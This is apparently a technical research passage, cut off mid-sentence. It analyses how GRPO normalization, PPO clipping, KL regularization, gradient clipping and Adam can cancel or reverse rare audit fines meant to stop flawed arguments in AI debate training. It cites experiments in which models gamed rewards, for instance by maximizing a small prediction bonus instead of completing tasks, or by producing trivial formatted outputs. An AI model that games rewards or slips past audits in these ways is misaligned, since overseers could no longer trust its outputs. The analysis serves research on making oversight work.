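In a group of 16, these are −3.87 and +0.26, whether the fine is 4, 200 or a million. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, proved that no advantage in a group can be larger than √(G − 1), whatever the rewards are. If the other answers earn different rewards, the fined answer approaches this limit as the fine grows. (Some software computes the variance with G − 1 in place of G, which lowers the two values to −3.75 and +0.25.)

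Larger groups raise the limit slowly. For a fined answer to get an advantage of −200, the group would need 40,001 answers.

The severe scheme uses large fines to make up for rare audits. Normalization removes most of the difference in size between the two schemes' fines, but the severe scheme's fines remain just as rare.

### Why the severe scheme now favours flaws

Suppose a group contains 8 honest and 8 flawed arguments. As before, honest arguments earn 0, flawed ones that escape the audit earn 1, and fined ones earn −199 or −3, depending on the scheme.

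Under the severe scheme, 92% of such groups contain no fine. Their rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so flawed arguments get an advantage of +1 and honest ones −1. Another 7.5% contain exactly one fine, which moves the mean to −12 and the standard deviation to 48.3. The fined argument then gets −3.87, the other seven flawed arguments get +0.27 each, and the honest ones get +0.25 each, so the eight flawed arguments average −0.25.

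A group with one fine therefore pushes the policy away from flawed arguments only a quarter as hard as a group without fines pushes it toward them. Groups with one fine are also about twelve times rarer. Averaged over all possible numbers of fines, the normalized advantage of a flawed argument is +0.90, so training favours flawed arguments even though they earn 1 less on average than honest ones.

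Under the mild scheme, a typical group has 4 fines, a mean reward of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. After normalization, fined arguments get an advantage of −1.67, flawed ones that escape a fine get +1, and honest ones get +0.33. Flawed arguments, fined or not, average −0.33 in this group. The average over all possible numbers of fines is −0.32, so training discourages flaws.

A larger fine would not make the severe scheme work. In a group with one fine, even an infinite fine would only change the flawed arguments' average advantage from −0.249 to −0.258. When 8 of 16 arguments are flawed, no fine deters flaws unless the trainer audits at least about 16% of debates. Raising the penalty weight automatically with a Lagrange multiplier has the same limit if the trainer normalizes advantages afterwards.

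The result also depends on how many of the 16 arguments are flawed:

| Flawed arguments in the group | Average advantage of a flaw, severe scheme | Average advantage of a flaw, mild scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.80 | 0 |
| 2 | +2.56 | −0.56 |
| 4 | +1.63 | −0.56 |
| 8 | +0.90 | −0.32 |
| 12 | +0.50 | −0.14 |

The first row shows a problem for the mild scheme too. When 15 of the 16 arguments earn 0, the other one's normalized advantage is +3.87 if its reward is positive and −3.87 if it is negative. A reward of −3 therefore counts as much as a reward of +1, and the two cancel when half the debates are audited. As a result, the mild scheme stops working on single flaws, which become the usual case once training has made flaws rare. For a single flaw, the trainer must audit more than half of the debates, whatever the fine. Clipping the total reward to the range from −1 to 1 led to the same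 threshold.

Whenever the two rewards in a group of two differ, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

The reversal happens because the divisor is 0.5 in groups without a fine and about 48 in groups with one, so normalization shrinks the penalties but not the rewards that favour flaws. Dividing every group by the same constant would not change the direction of training. Using very large groups has nearly the same effect, because nearly all of them contain several fines. With half the arguments flawed, the severe scheme begins to discourage flaws at about 700 arguments per group.

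### A similar reversal in forecasting

In the closest published experiment, *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, researchers trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average for an honest probability, and it severely penalizes a confident forecast that turns out wrong.

GRPO produced overconfident forecasts. In a small simulation with 20 kinds of event, the model moved to the most extreme forecasts available, 1% or 99%. Its calibration error, the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division by the standard deviation. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The error was 0.292 with the division and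 0.036 without it. PPO was also well calibrated in both tests.

Their explanation has the same form as the calculation above. Once most forecasts are above 50%, rewards within a group vary more when the event fails to happen, so the trainer divides by a larger number in exactly the groups where overconfidence is penalized. In their experiments a single outcome scored the whole group, whereas audits fall on individual debates. Their result still shows that this division can reverse what a random penalty teaches a real language model. The reversal would have been easy to miss, because the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% was almost the same with every method.

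*AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a method for training forecasting agents, derives that dividing by the standard deviation of the scores within a group leaves the best forecast unchanged only if that standard deviation is the same whichever outcome occurs. The method's developers left the division out.

### What one fine does to the rest of its group

A fine also shrinks differences in advantage that have nothing to do with the audit. In the group of 8 honest and 8 flawed arguments, the advantages of two arguments that earn 1 and 0 differ by 2 without a fine, but by 0.02 when one argument in the group is fined. This is harmless here because the difference rewards flaws. But if the judge also scores clear arguments higher than muddled ones, a fine in the group shrinks the advantage gap between them about a hundredfold too.

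Li and colleagues measured this effect on 5,000 groups of 16 answers scored by a reward model, shifting one score in each group by 16 times the standard deviation of all the scores. In the typical group, the divisor grew 27-fold and only 3.6% of the contrast between the other answers remained. Subtracting a robust average instead of the mean didn't help, because the divisor was still too large.

Their remedy limits how far each reward can count from the group's centre before they compute the standard deviation. This preserved 52% of the contrast. In training on mathematics problems, it raised average accuracy across five tests by 1 percentage point. The method makes sense when an extreme reward is probably an error. For a deliberate fine, it has the same drawback as the bounded rewards in the last section, because with the settings from their experiment, flawed arguments would keep a positive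 average advantage even in a group that contains a fine.

### Leaving out the division

The simplest alternative is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as part of *Dr. GRPO* ("GRPO Done Right"). They were concerned that dividing makes very easy and very hard questions count for more, because their standard deviations are smaller. When 15 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

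Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that only the division changes what training optimizes. Subtracting the group mean from each answer's reward gives the same advantage as subtracting the average reward of the other answers, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G. They also show that the division is often harmless, because when every reward is 0 or 1 it changes only how strongly each group's update favours right answers over wrong ones. This no longer holds with audits, because they add a third, much lower reward at random.

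Without the division, the severe scheme again gives the right average advantages. In the example with 8 flawed arguments, the flawed ones average −0.5 and the honest ones +0.5, a difference of 1. But all the noise also returns. In a group with one fine, the fined argument gets an advantage of −187 and each of the others gets +12 or +13.

Experiments on dropping the division have had mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it made answers better and more varied when the rewards came from a noisy reward model, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on four tasks, and its best success rates averaged 67.5% with GRPO and 55.8% with Dr. GRPO. Almost the whole gap came from FrozenLake, a task in which the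 agent crosses slippery ice and often slides in an unintended direction. GRPO reached 70.9% there and Dr. GRPO 23.2%, which shows that leaving out the division can greatly lower the success rate. However, FrozenLake rewards only success or failure, so it has random outcomes but no rare, large penalty.

### Dividing by the batch's standard deviation

A compromise is to subtract the group mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every group in the batch then has the same divisor, and the batch is more likely than a single group to contain a penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared the two divisors on mathematics problems, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and batches of 1,024 answers. The batch's standard deviation gave more stable training and better accuracy. They also found that removing the standard deviation from batch-level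 normalization helped on easy problems, where nearly all answers earn the same reward and the divisor is tiny, but made little difference on hard ones.

For the severe scheme, the benefit depends on how many fines a batch contains. With 512 debates, half of them flawed, about 8% of batches have no fine, and the average advantage of a flaw drops from +0.90 to +0.05, which still slightly encourages flaws. If only 10% of the debates are flawed, 60% of batches have no fine and the average is about +1.7. The batch would then need roughly 3,000 debates before training discouraged flaws. The mild scheme discourages flaws at either flaw rate, because a batch of 512 almost always contains many fines.

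### Normalizing each reward separately

Many developers add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that normalizing the sum discards information. In a group of two answers, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both rewards. Their method normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes the sum over the batch.

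They tested it by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared its tool calls with the right ones. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
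| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model learned to choose tools about as well as before but never learned the format. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the format reward is small next to the correctness reward. The division gives the format reward more weight in groups where answers are equally correct and differ only in format.

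GDPO suits a trainer who wants every reward to matter equally, but under the severe scheme, the fine must matter far more than the judge's reward. If the trainer treats the fine and the judge's reward as separate rewards, the size of the fine cancels out and only its frequency matters. The table shows the average advantage of a flawed argument in a batch of 512 debates, when half the arguments in every group of 16 are flawed. The GDPO values are taken before its final batch step.

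| Method | Severe scheme | Mild scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Group mean, group standard deviation (GRPO) | +0.90 | −0.32 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| Each reward separately (GDPO) | +0.98 | +0.42 |

With equal weights, GDPO favours flaws even under the mild scheme. The trainer can correct this by giving the normalized fine a weight above about 1.7 under the mild scheme and about 50 under the severe one. The final step divides by the batch's standard deviation, which again depends on how many fines the batch contains.

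### Small rewards stretched to full size

The same cancellation can make a tiny reward far too powerful. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to do household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. A model earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. It also received a very small reward whenever its prediction of its next observation became more accurate, and a small penalty when it became less accurate. Over an episode, these could add up to at most 0.1, which is 1% of the reward for completing the task.

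Early in training, however, all attempts at a task often failed. The main differences within such a group then came from the prediction reward, and the division stretched them to full size. The model learned to make its surroundings predictable instead of completing the task. In the main experiment, its predictions became perfect and its success rate fell to about 1%. Reducing the prediction reward to a third or a tenth of its size made no difference to the outcome, and the largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9. (The groups had only four attempts, but the software normalized over every step of those attempts, up to 200 values, which allows advantages of about 14.)

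Removing only the division brought success back to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. Normalizing the prediction reward separately, as in GDPO, prevented the collapse, but two such runs ended at 31.2% and 42.2%. Discarding the groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Most of these variants had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The collapse, however, occurred in all eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the ordinary normalization.

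A debate trainer could run into this problem once the fines have made nearly all arguments honest. Most groups then contain no flaws, and every argument in them earns 0 in the running example. If the trainer has also added a bonus of 0.01 for brevity, that bonus alone determines the advantages in those groups, and the shortest arguments can get advantages as large as those a fine of 200 produces.

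## Do ratio clipping and KL regularization cap the penalty?

If the trainer leaves out the division by the standard deviation, a penalty keeps its full size, but PPO and GRPO have two other ways to restrain the resulting update. *Ratio clipping* limits how far one batch can change the probability of an action. *KL regularization* lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before training. With clipping, most of a large penalty can have no effect. KL regularization only raises the penalty needed to change the policy's behavior, except in a few setups where it also caps the penalty's effect.

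### The gradient after a penalty

After the first of PPO's gradient steps on a batch, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the debates, so the trainer weights each action by the ratio r of its current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximizing the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

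The clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A common choice for ε is 0.2. If the advantage A is negative, there are three cases:

| Ratio r | Objective | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 0.8·A, a constant | None |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | r·A | Lowers its probability |
| Above 1.2 | r·A | Lowers its probability, with a force that grows with r |

Whether the gradient is clipped doesn't depend on the size of the advantage A. With ε = 0.2, once the action has lost a fifth of its probability, its gradient is zero, whether the penalty was 4, 200 or a million. *BAPO* (2025) shows this explicitly by splitting the PPO gradient by the sign of the advantage. Actions with a negative advantage contribute only while the probability ratio r is above 1 − ε.

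If each penalized batch lowers the flaw's probability exactly to this limit, halving that probability takes about 3 such batches, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 takes about 21. With 512 debates per batch, the severe scheme needs about 850 batches to get 21 that contain a fine, even if the flaw's probability never rises between them. The mild scheme needs about 32 batches, although its smaller fines may take more gradient steps to reach the limit in each one.

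### Falls that clipping does not prevent

On the first step of each batch, the current policy and the sampling policy are the same, so r is 1. As *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the clip is then inactive and the update is the ordinary policy gradient. Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice, and with only one step, clipping has almost no effect.

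In the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.05, a single fine of 200 cut the probability of a flaw from 10% to about one in 70,000. Clipping would not have changed that, because the whole fall happened in one step. With a learning rate of 0.001, the same fine cuts the probability to 8.5% on the first step and 7.4% on the second, and clipping then removes its gradient. A fine of 2,000 would overshoot the clipping limit on the first step, cutting the probability to 1.8%. So a larger fine can still cause a larger fall, but only by overshooting the limit, which clipping is supposed to prevent.

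Clipping also applies to each token separately. If ten tokens of an argument each lose a fifth of their probability, the passage keeps about 11% of its original probability. A variant called group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole answer, but Lambert's formula for that ratio is a geometric mean over the tokens, so a long answer can still lose nearly all its probability without exceeding the clipping limit. The limit matters most when a flaw depends on a single choice, such as the token that commits the debater to a false claim.

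Because the limit is relative, it also allows the probabilities of common actions to change much more than those of rare ones. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) compares a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a modest change in ratio but a large one in behaviour, with a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, a hundredfold change that hardly affects the policy. The frequency of a flaw that appears in 90% of arguments can therefore fall by 18 percentage points in one batch, but that of a flaw that appears in 0.1% can fall by only 0.02 points.

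*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes DPPO, which directly limits how much the policy's probabilities can change. In its simplest form, the sampled token's probability may change by at most a fixed amount δ. With δ at 0.05, a penalty could remove a flaw that has a 5% probability in a single batch, while a flaw at 99% would need about 20 batches. For a rare flaw, an absolute limit like this would therefore let more of the penalty take effect than ratio clipping does. *BandPO* (2026) keeps the clip but computes its bounds from the action's probability, and *TROLL* (2025) replaces the clip with a projection that enforces a limit on how much the policy changes. These methods were designed to make training on ordinary rewards more stable and efficient.

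### Small steps and large steps

The effect of clipping depends on the size of the steps. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled GRPO as a choice among a few kinds of answer, some good and some bad. They found that when the steps are small compared with ε, clipping doesn't change the average direction of training, to a first approximation. A policy that rarely reaches the clipping limit responds to a penalty as it would without clipping.

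The opposite extreme is a policy that reaches the limit in every batch. Suppose again that 10% of arguments are flawed and each batch has 512 debates. About 60% of batches contain no fine, and each of them can multiply the probability of a flaw by 1.2. The other 40% can multiply it by only 0.8. On average, the logarithm of the probability then rises by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02

so flaws become about 2% more common per batch. The fine has become a vote against flaws in the batches that contain it, and the other batches outvote it. To discourage flaws in this extreme case, the trainer would need a fine in at least 45% of batches. The mild scheme easily meets that condition at a flaw rate of 10%.

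Real training should lie somewhere in between, because the reward of 1 for an unpunished flaw is much less likely than a fine of 200 to push the policy to its limit. But the limit on how far the flaw rate can fall matters even if its rises are small. At a flaw rate of 1%, about one batch in twenty contains a fine, so a rise of only 1.2% in each of the other batches cancels a fall of 20%.

### Large ratios and late audits

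The third case in the table has no limit. If an action has become much more likely since the trainer sampled it, r is large, and r·A can be far larger than the advantage. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with a ratio of about 900, caused by numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. Normalization limits the advantage in a group of 16 to −3.87, but multiplying that by 900 gives almost −3,500.

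Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem when they trained a program to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their training data came from many older versions of the policy, so large ratios were common. They added a second limit for negative advantages, a method now known as *dual-clip PPO*:

max( min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ), c·A )

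Here c is a constant greater than 1. When r exceeds c, the objective is flat, so the action contributes no gradient. The code that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduce from verl, a framework for training language models, applies this second clip to negative advantages.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, tested the effect of large ratios on a 7-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with images. Without KL regularization, three common methods including GRPO collapsed partway through training. GRPO stayed stable when the researchers added either a dual clip at c = 3 or a term that discouraged moving away from the policy that generated the batch. Their own method avoids the problem by using the logarithm of r in the objective, so a large ratio doesn't multiply the gradient. When they removed clipping from their method, the model's answers shrank to trivial outputs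 that earned the reward for correct formatting, even though only about 1% of ratios in these experiments reached a clip.

Liu and colleagues point out that the dual clip stops many penalized tokens from affecting training. With c = 3, a fine has no effect on a flaw whose probability has more than tripled since the debate, which is when the trainer most needs the fine to work.

Slow audits would make clipping more likely to discard the penalty. If an expert takes days to check an argument and training continues meanwhile, the policy will have changed by the time the penalty is applied. The ordinary clip discards the penalty if the probability of the flawed tokens has fallen by more than a fifth, and the dual clip discards it if that probability has more than tripled. A statistical model in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* predicts that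 the share of penalized tokens lost to the two clips grows as the data get older, until the average token's log probability has fallen by about 1.1. The trainer could pause until the audit is finished, or apply the penalty without the ratio, which would bias the gradient.

### Experiments with the clip width

Schulman and colleagues varied ε on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO scored 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without any limit it scored −0.39, because on one task it ended up far worse than the untrained policy.

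Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and changed only the lower limit, which stops penalized tokens from losing more probability. Switching it off reduced average accuracy from 38.0% to 35.6%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 50.2%. Each setting had only three runs, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points for accuracy and 2.7 to 4.7 points for the share solved, so the evidence is weak, especially for the second difference. The model's choice of words also became less varied, as their theory predicts. When one token is very likely, the tokens that lose more than a fifth of their probability are mostly unlikely ones. The lower limit helps preserve these tokens, which is useful when they lead to rare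 good ideas but would also preserve rare flaws.

All these experiments used ordinary rewards. They show that removing the limit can be harmful, but they don't test how a different ε would change the effect of a rare penalty.

### What KL regularization charges for giving up a flaw

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over texts y that the policy writes, in units called *nats*. The trainer subtracts it from the reward with a weight β and maximizes

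E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one text to another can't improve this objective. The value of R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must therefore be the same for every text, which gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a formal derivation. As Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, note, only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β.

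Because audits are random, R(y) here is the expected reward of a text. Let f be the share of flawed arguments under the reference policy, and m the amount by which a flawed argument earns less than an honest one on average. After training, the odds of a flawed argument against an honest one are

f/(1 − f) · exp(−m/β)

In the running example m is 1 under both schemes, so they have the same optimum.

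The cost of removing the flaw completely is also easy to calculate. The cheapest way is to keep the reference policy's honest arguments in the same proportions and drop the rest. Each honest argument then becomes 1/(1 − f) times as likely, so the divergence is −ln(1 − f). The table shows this cost and the share of flawed arguments at the optimum:

| Flawed under the reference | Cost of complete removal | Flawed at the optimum, β = 0.1 | Flawed at the optimum, β = 1 |
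|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 nats | 0.0005% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 0.005% | 27% |
| 90% | 2.3 nats | 0.04% | 77% |
| 99% | 4.6 nats | 0.45% | 97% |

Even if a flaw appears in 99% of arguments, removing it completely adds only 4.6 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that means a KL penalty of 0.46 in reward, less than the average loss of 1 from a flawed argument. At β = 1, the flaw remains in 97% of arguments, but the trainer can cut that to 0.45% by raising the expected fine from 2 to 11, which raises the average loss m from 1 to 10. At the optimum, then, KL regularization penalizes abandoning a behaviour but does not cap the effect of a fine.

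The effect also depends on the direction of the divergence. If the trainer averages over texts from the reference policy instead, the divergence becomes infinite when training removes any behaviour completely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for this version, in which the share of a disfavoured behaviour is roughly proportional to β divided by the reward gap. With f at 10%, β at 0.1 and m at 1, about 0.9% of arguments would still have the flaw, compared with 0.0005% in the usual version. Cutting the 0.9% by a factor of ten would take a reward gap about ten times as large.

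### When KL regularization does act as a cap

Some algorithms put a hard limit on the divergence in each update. TRPO maximizes the expected advantage while keeping the new policy within a set divergence of the one that generated the batch, so multiplying all advantages by 200 doesn't change the size of the step. In the one-parameter example with 10% of arguments flawed and a limit of 0.01 nats, each update takes the flaw rate to about 6.5% or about 15%, depending only on the sign of the estimated gradient. Since 60% of the severe scheme's batches contain no fine, flaws become more common. This may be part of why the simulated ant that Paul and colleagues trained with TRPO ended up breaking its speed limit half the time. In a network with many parameters, the fine also affects the direction of the step, and in a batch that contains one it can use up most of the allowed divergence, leaving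 little for learning anything else.

Early stopping works similarly. If the trainer stops taking steps on a batch once the divergence passes a threshold, a larger penalty mostly makes it stop sooner. As with clipping, a large enough first step can still overshoot.

Schulman and colleagues also tried adjusting β automatically. After each update, their method doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times its target and halves β if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. If every batch contained large fines, β would rise until it cancelled most of the effect of their size. Rare fines are harder to handle because β settles at a low value during a long run of small rewards, so the next fine can still cause a large change before β rises.

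A fixed KL coefficient β can cap the penalty's effect when the trainer normalizes rewards. PPO usually subtracts the KL term from the reward, but standard GRPO puts it separately in the loss, as Lambert explains. Normalization then limits the advantage the penalty produces but not the KL term. Suppose the reference policy writes flawed arguments half the time, the groups have 16 answers, β is 1, and the trainer penalizes every flaw. The penalty and the KL term balance when about 3% of arguments are flawed, and a larger penalty doesn't lower that rate. With β at 0.1, they balance at a rate so low that the cap hardly matters.

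KL regularization also affects training between audits. Rad and colleagues show that it pulls the log-odds of bad answers back toward their reference value, with a force proportional to β times the distance. In the debate example, this works like a bonus for flawed arguments. If fines have cut the flaw rate from 10% to 1%, the log-odds have fallen by 2.4, so the bonus is 0.24 at β = 0.1 and 2.4 at β = 1. An unpunished flaw then effectively earns a reward of 1.24 or 3.4 instead of 1. Exact gradients would balance this bonus against the expected fine. But the pull acts in every batch, while a fine acts only in batches with an audit, where clipping may limit its effect. A large β can therefore cause small increases in the flaw rate between fines that cancel each clipped decrease.

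### Experiments with the KL weight

On the robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues tried fixed values of β from 0.3 to 10, measuring divergence from the policy that generated the batch, and the scores stayed between 0.62 and 0.72. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, KL regularization toward the starting model lowered the overall score from 1.11 to 1.05, where the untrained model scores 1. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now turn KL regularization off, so it can't weaken a penalty in their runs.

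Wang and colleagues kept KL regularization on in their audit experiments, subtracting the KL term from the reward with β at 0.005. They did not use standard-deviation normalization. With the same expected fine, the most negative advantage was −28.7 when they audited 2% of answers and −7.5 when they audited 20%. They varied β only in runs without audits. In those runs, true quality fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations by the end of training with β at 0.001, and by at most 0.007 with β at 0.01 or 0.05.

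In their runs without audits, the policies built on the Qwen model ended 112 to 119 nats from the reference, for a KL penalty of about 0.6 in reward. Removing a flaw found in 99% of answers would add at most 4.6 nats, or about 0.02 in reward. With such a small β, the KL penalty is unlikely to explain why a severe fine fails.

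## What do gradient clipping and the Adam optimizer do to a penalty spike?

Ratio clipping and KL regularization change the objective that the trainer maximizes. After computing the gradient of that objective, most training software shortens it if it is unusually long, then passes it to an *optimizer*, the rule that sets how far each parameter moves. Both steps depend on the size of the gradient, so they treat a rare fine of 200 very differently from a frequent fine of 4.

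### Shortening a long gradient

A gradient contains one number for each parameter. Its length, or *norm*, is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Gradient-norm clipping* replaces the batch gradient g with

min(1, c/‖g‖) · g

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter gradients unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.0 as the typical value of c for training language models with reinforcement learning. It warns that without clipping, one bad batch can produce a gradient 100 times the normal length and ruin the model in a single step.

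Suppose c is 1, the ordinary debates in a batch produce a gradient of length 1, and a fine adds a component 200 times as long. Clipping divides the whole gradient by about 200, so the fine contributes about 1 and the ordinary debates contribute about 0.005. The model learns almost nothing from the other debates in that batch, and the fine has no more influence than an ordinary batch would.

Gradient clipping shortens the step caused by a penalty spike, but the step still points almost exactly where the penalty pushes it. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in GRPO training. Numerical errors in the probability ratios of a few penalized tokens produced gradients with norms between 10² and 10¹¹. Because norm clipping didn't change the direction of the steps, a single token could dominate a batch. In one run the training reward fell from 0.59 to 0.01 and never recovered.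 This happened only with a method that trains very few parameters, and the dual clip described in the last section fixed it.

Clipping can turn the average gradient from negative to positive, as it does for the one-parameter debater. With 10% of arguments flawed and 512 debates in a batch, the severe scheme gives a gradient of about +0.09 in the 60% of batches without a fine and −0.26 or lower in the rest. A clipping threshold c of 0.09 changes the gradient in every batch with a fine to −0.09. The average is then 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.09, or about +0.02, so training encourages flaws.

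Training discourages flaws only if the clipping threshold c is above about 0.135. As flaws become rarer, this minimum rises to about 0.195, half of the 0.39 that a single fine contributes to the batch gradient. The expected fine is 2 and the gain from a flaw is 1, so training starts to encourage flaws once clipping removes more than half of the fine. Under the mild scheme, one fine contributes only about 0.008, so clipping at 0.09 doesn't have this effect.

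The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also advises that if clipping acts on more than 20% of steps, the learning rate is probably too high or the batch too small. Under the severe scheme, 40% of the batches in this example contain a fine. A larger batch would help, because averaging over more debates brings each gradient closer to the true one before clipping, but a lower learning rate wouldn't change the sign of the average update.

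### A bias that small steps cannot remove

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how large this error can be. Without sampling noise in the gradient, clipping only slows training, because it shortens each step without changing its direction. With noise, the average clipped gradient can also point in a different direction from the true gradient, and training then settles near the wrong point, however small the steps.

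Their proof uses a function that closely resembles a rare fine. With probability p, the loss is ½(x + a)², and otherwise it is ½x². On average, the best value of x is −pa. If p is 0.01 and a is 200, as in the severe scheme, the best value is −2. With c at 1, however, clipping reduces the rare gradient from about 200 to 1. Training then settles at about −0.01, so clipping removes 99.5% of the rare term's effect.

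In general, if σ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise, Koloskova and colleagues can guarantee only that the true gradient shrinks to a length of the order of

min(σ, σ²/c)

They also proved that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the noise. Raising c above σ reduces the error, and in their example the error disappears once c is about as large as the rare gradient itself, but clipping at that level no longer protects the model from a fine. If the noise is symmetric, large errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. Audit noise is very asymmetric, since a flawed argument usually earns slightly more than its average and occasionally earns far less.

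Theorists accept the bias from clipping because plain gradient descent can fail to converge when gradient noise is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise*. In the theory of clipping, the variance may even be infinite. Lowering the clipping threshold reduces variance but increases bias. The paper proves that with suitable thresholds and step sizes, training with clipping converges with high probability at close to the best possible rate.

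This is a weaker reason to clip a fine of 200, which has finite variance. The analysis by Nguyen and colleagues also relies on thresholds that leave most gradients unclipped and balance bias against variance. A developer who sets c to 1.0 out of habit has not balanced the two for a rare penalty.

### Penalties as outliers

Heavy-tailed gradients also appear in reinforcement learning without deliberately added penalties. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured PPO's gradients on eight simulated MuJoCo robot tasks. The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. On the first step of each batch, the extreme values came entirely from the advantages, mainly the negative ones. On later steps, large probability ratios made the tails even heavier.

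PPO's clipping offset most of the effect of the probability ratios but left outliers among the advantages. When the researchers cut off the most negative advantages at a threshold tuned for each task, performance improved on five of the eight tasks. They traced these outliers to a critic that overestimated the value of some actions, so the cutoff mostly removed the critic's errors rather than deliberate penalties.

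They also replaced PPO's clipping with a *median of means*. The trainer splits a batch into blocks, averages the gradient within each block, and takes a kind of median of those averages, so a few extreme blocks have little influence. On seven tasks, this performed nearly as well as ordinary PPO and clearly better than PPO without clipping.

Under the severe scheme, the method would discard nearly every fine. With eight blocks of 64 debates and 10% of arguments flawed, only about 6% of blocks contain a fine, so the median almost always comes from blocks without one. Each block would need nearly 700 debates for even half the blocks to contain a fine. Under the mild scheme, most blocks of 64 debates already discourage flaws.

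### Adam's two averages

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced the optimizer that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, still describe as the default for training neural networks. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The parameter then moves by α · m/√v, where α is the learning rate. (The full rule also has a correction for the start of training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 for m and β₂ = 0.999 for v. A gradient's weight in each average shrinks by a factor of β at every step, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, which is 10 for m and 1,000 for v.

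If every gradient becomes 200 times as large, m and √v also grow 200-fold, so the steps stay the same. Multiplying all rewards by a constant therefore has no effect once v has adjusted. A fine is different because it enlarges only a few gradients.

Suppose a parameter has had gradients near zero for a long time and then receives one very large gradient. That gradient adds a tenth of its size to m and √0.001, or about 3.2%, of its size to √v. Its size cancels, and the step is

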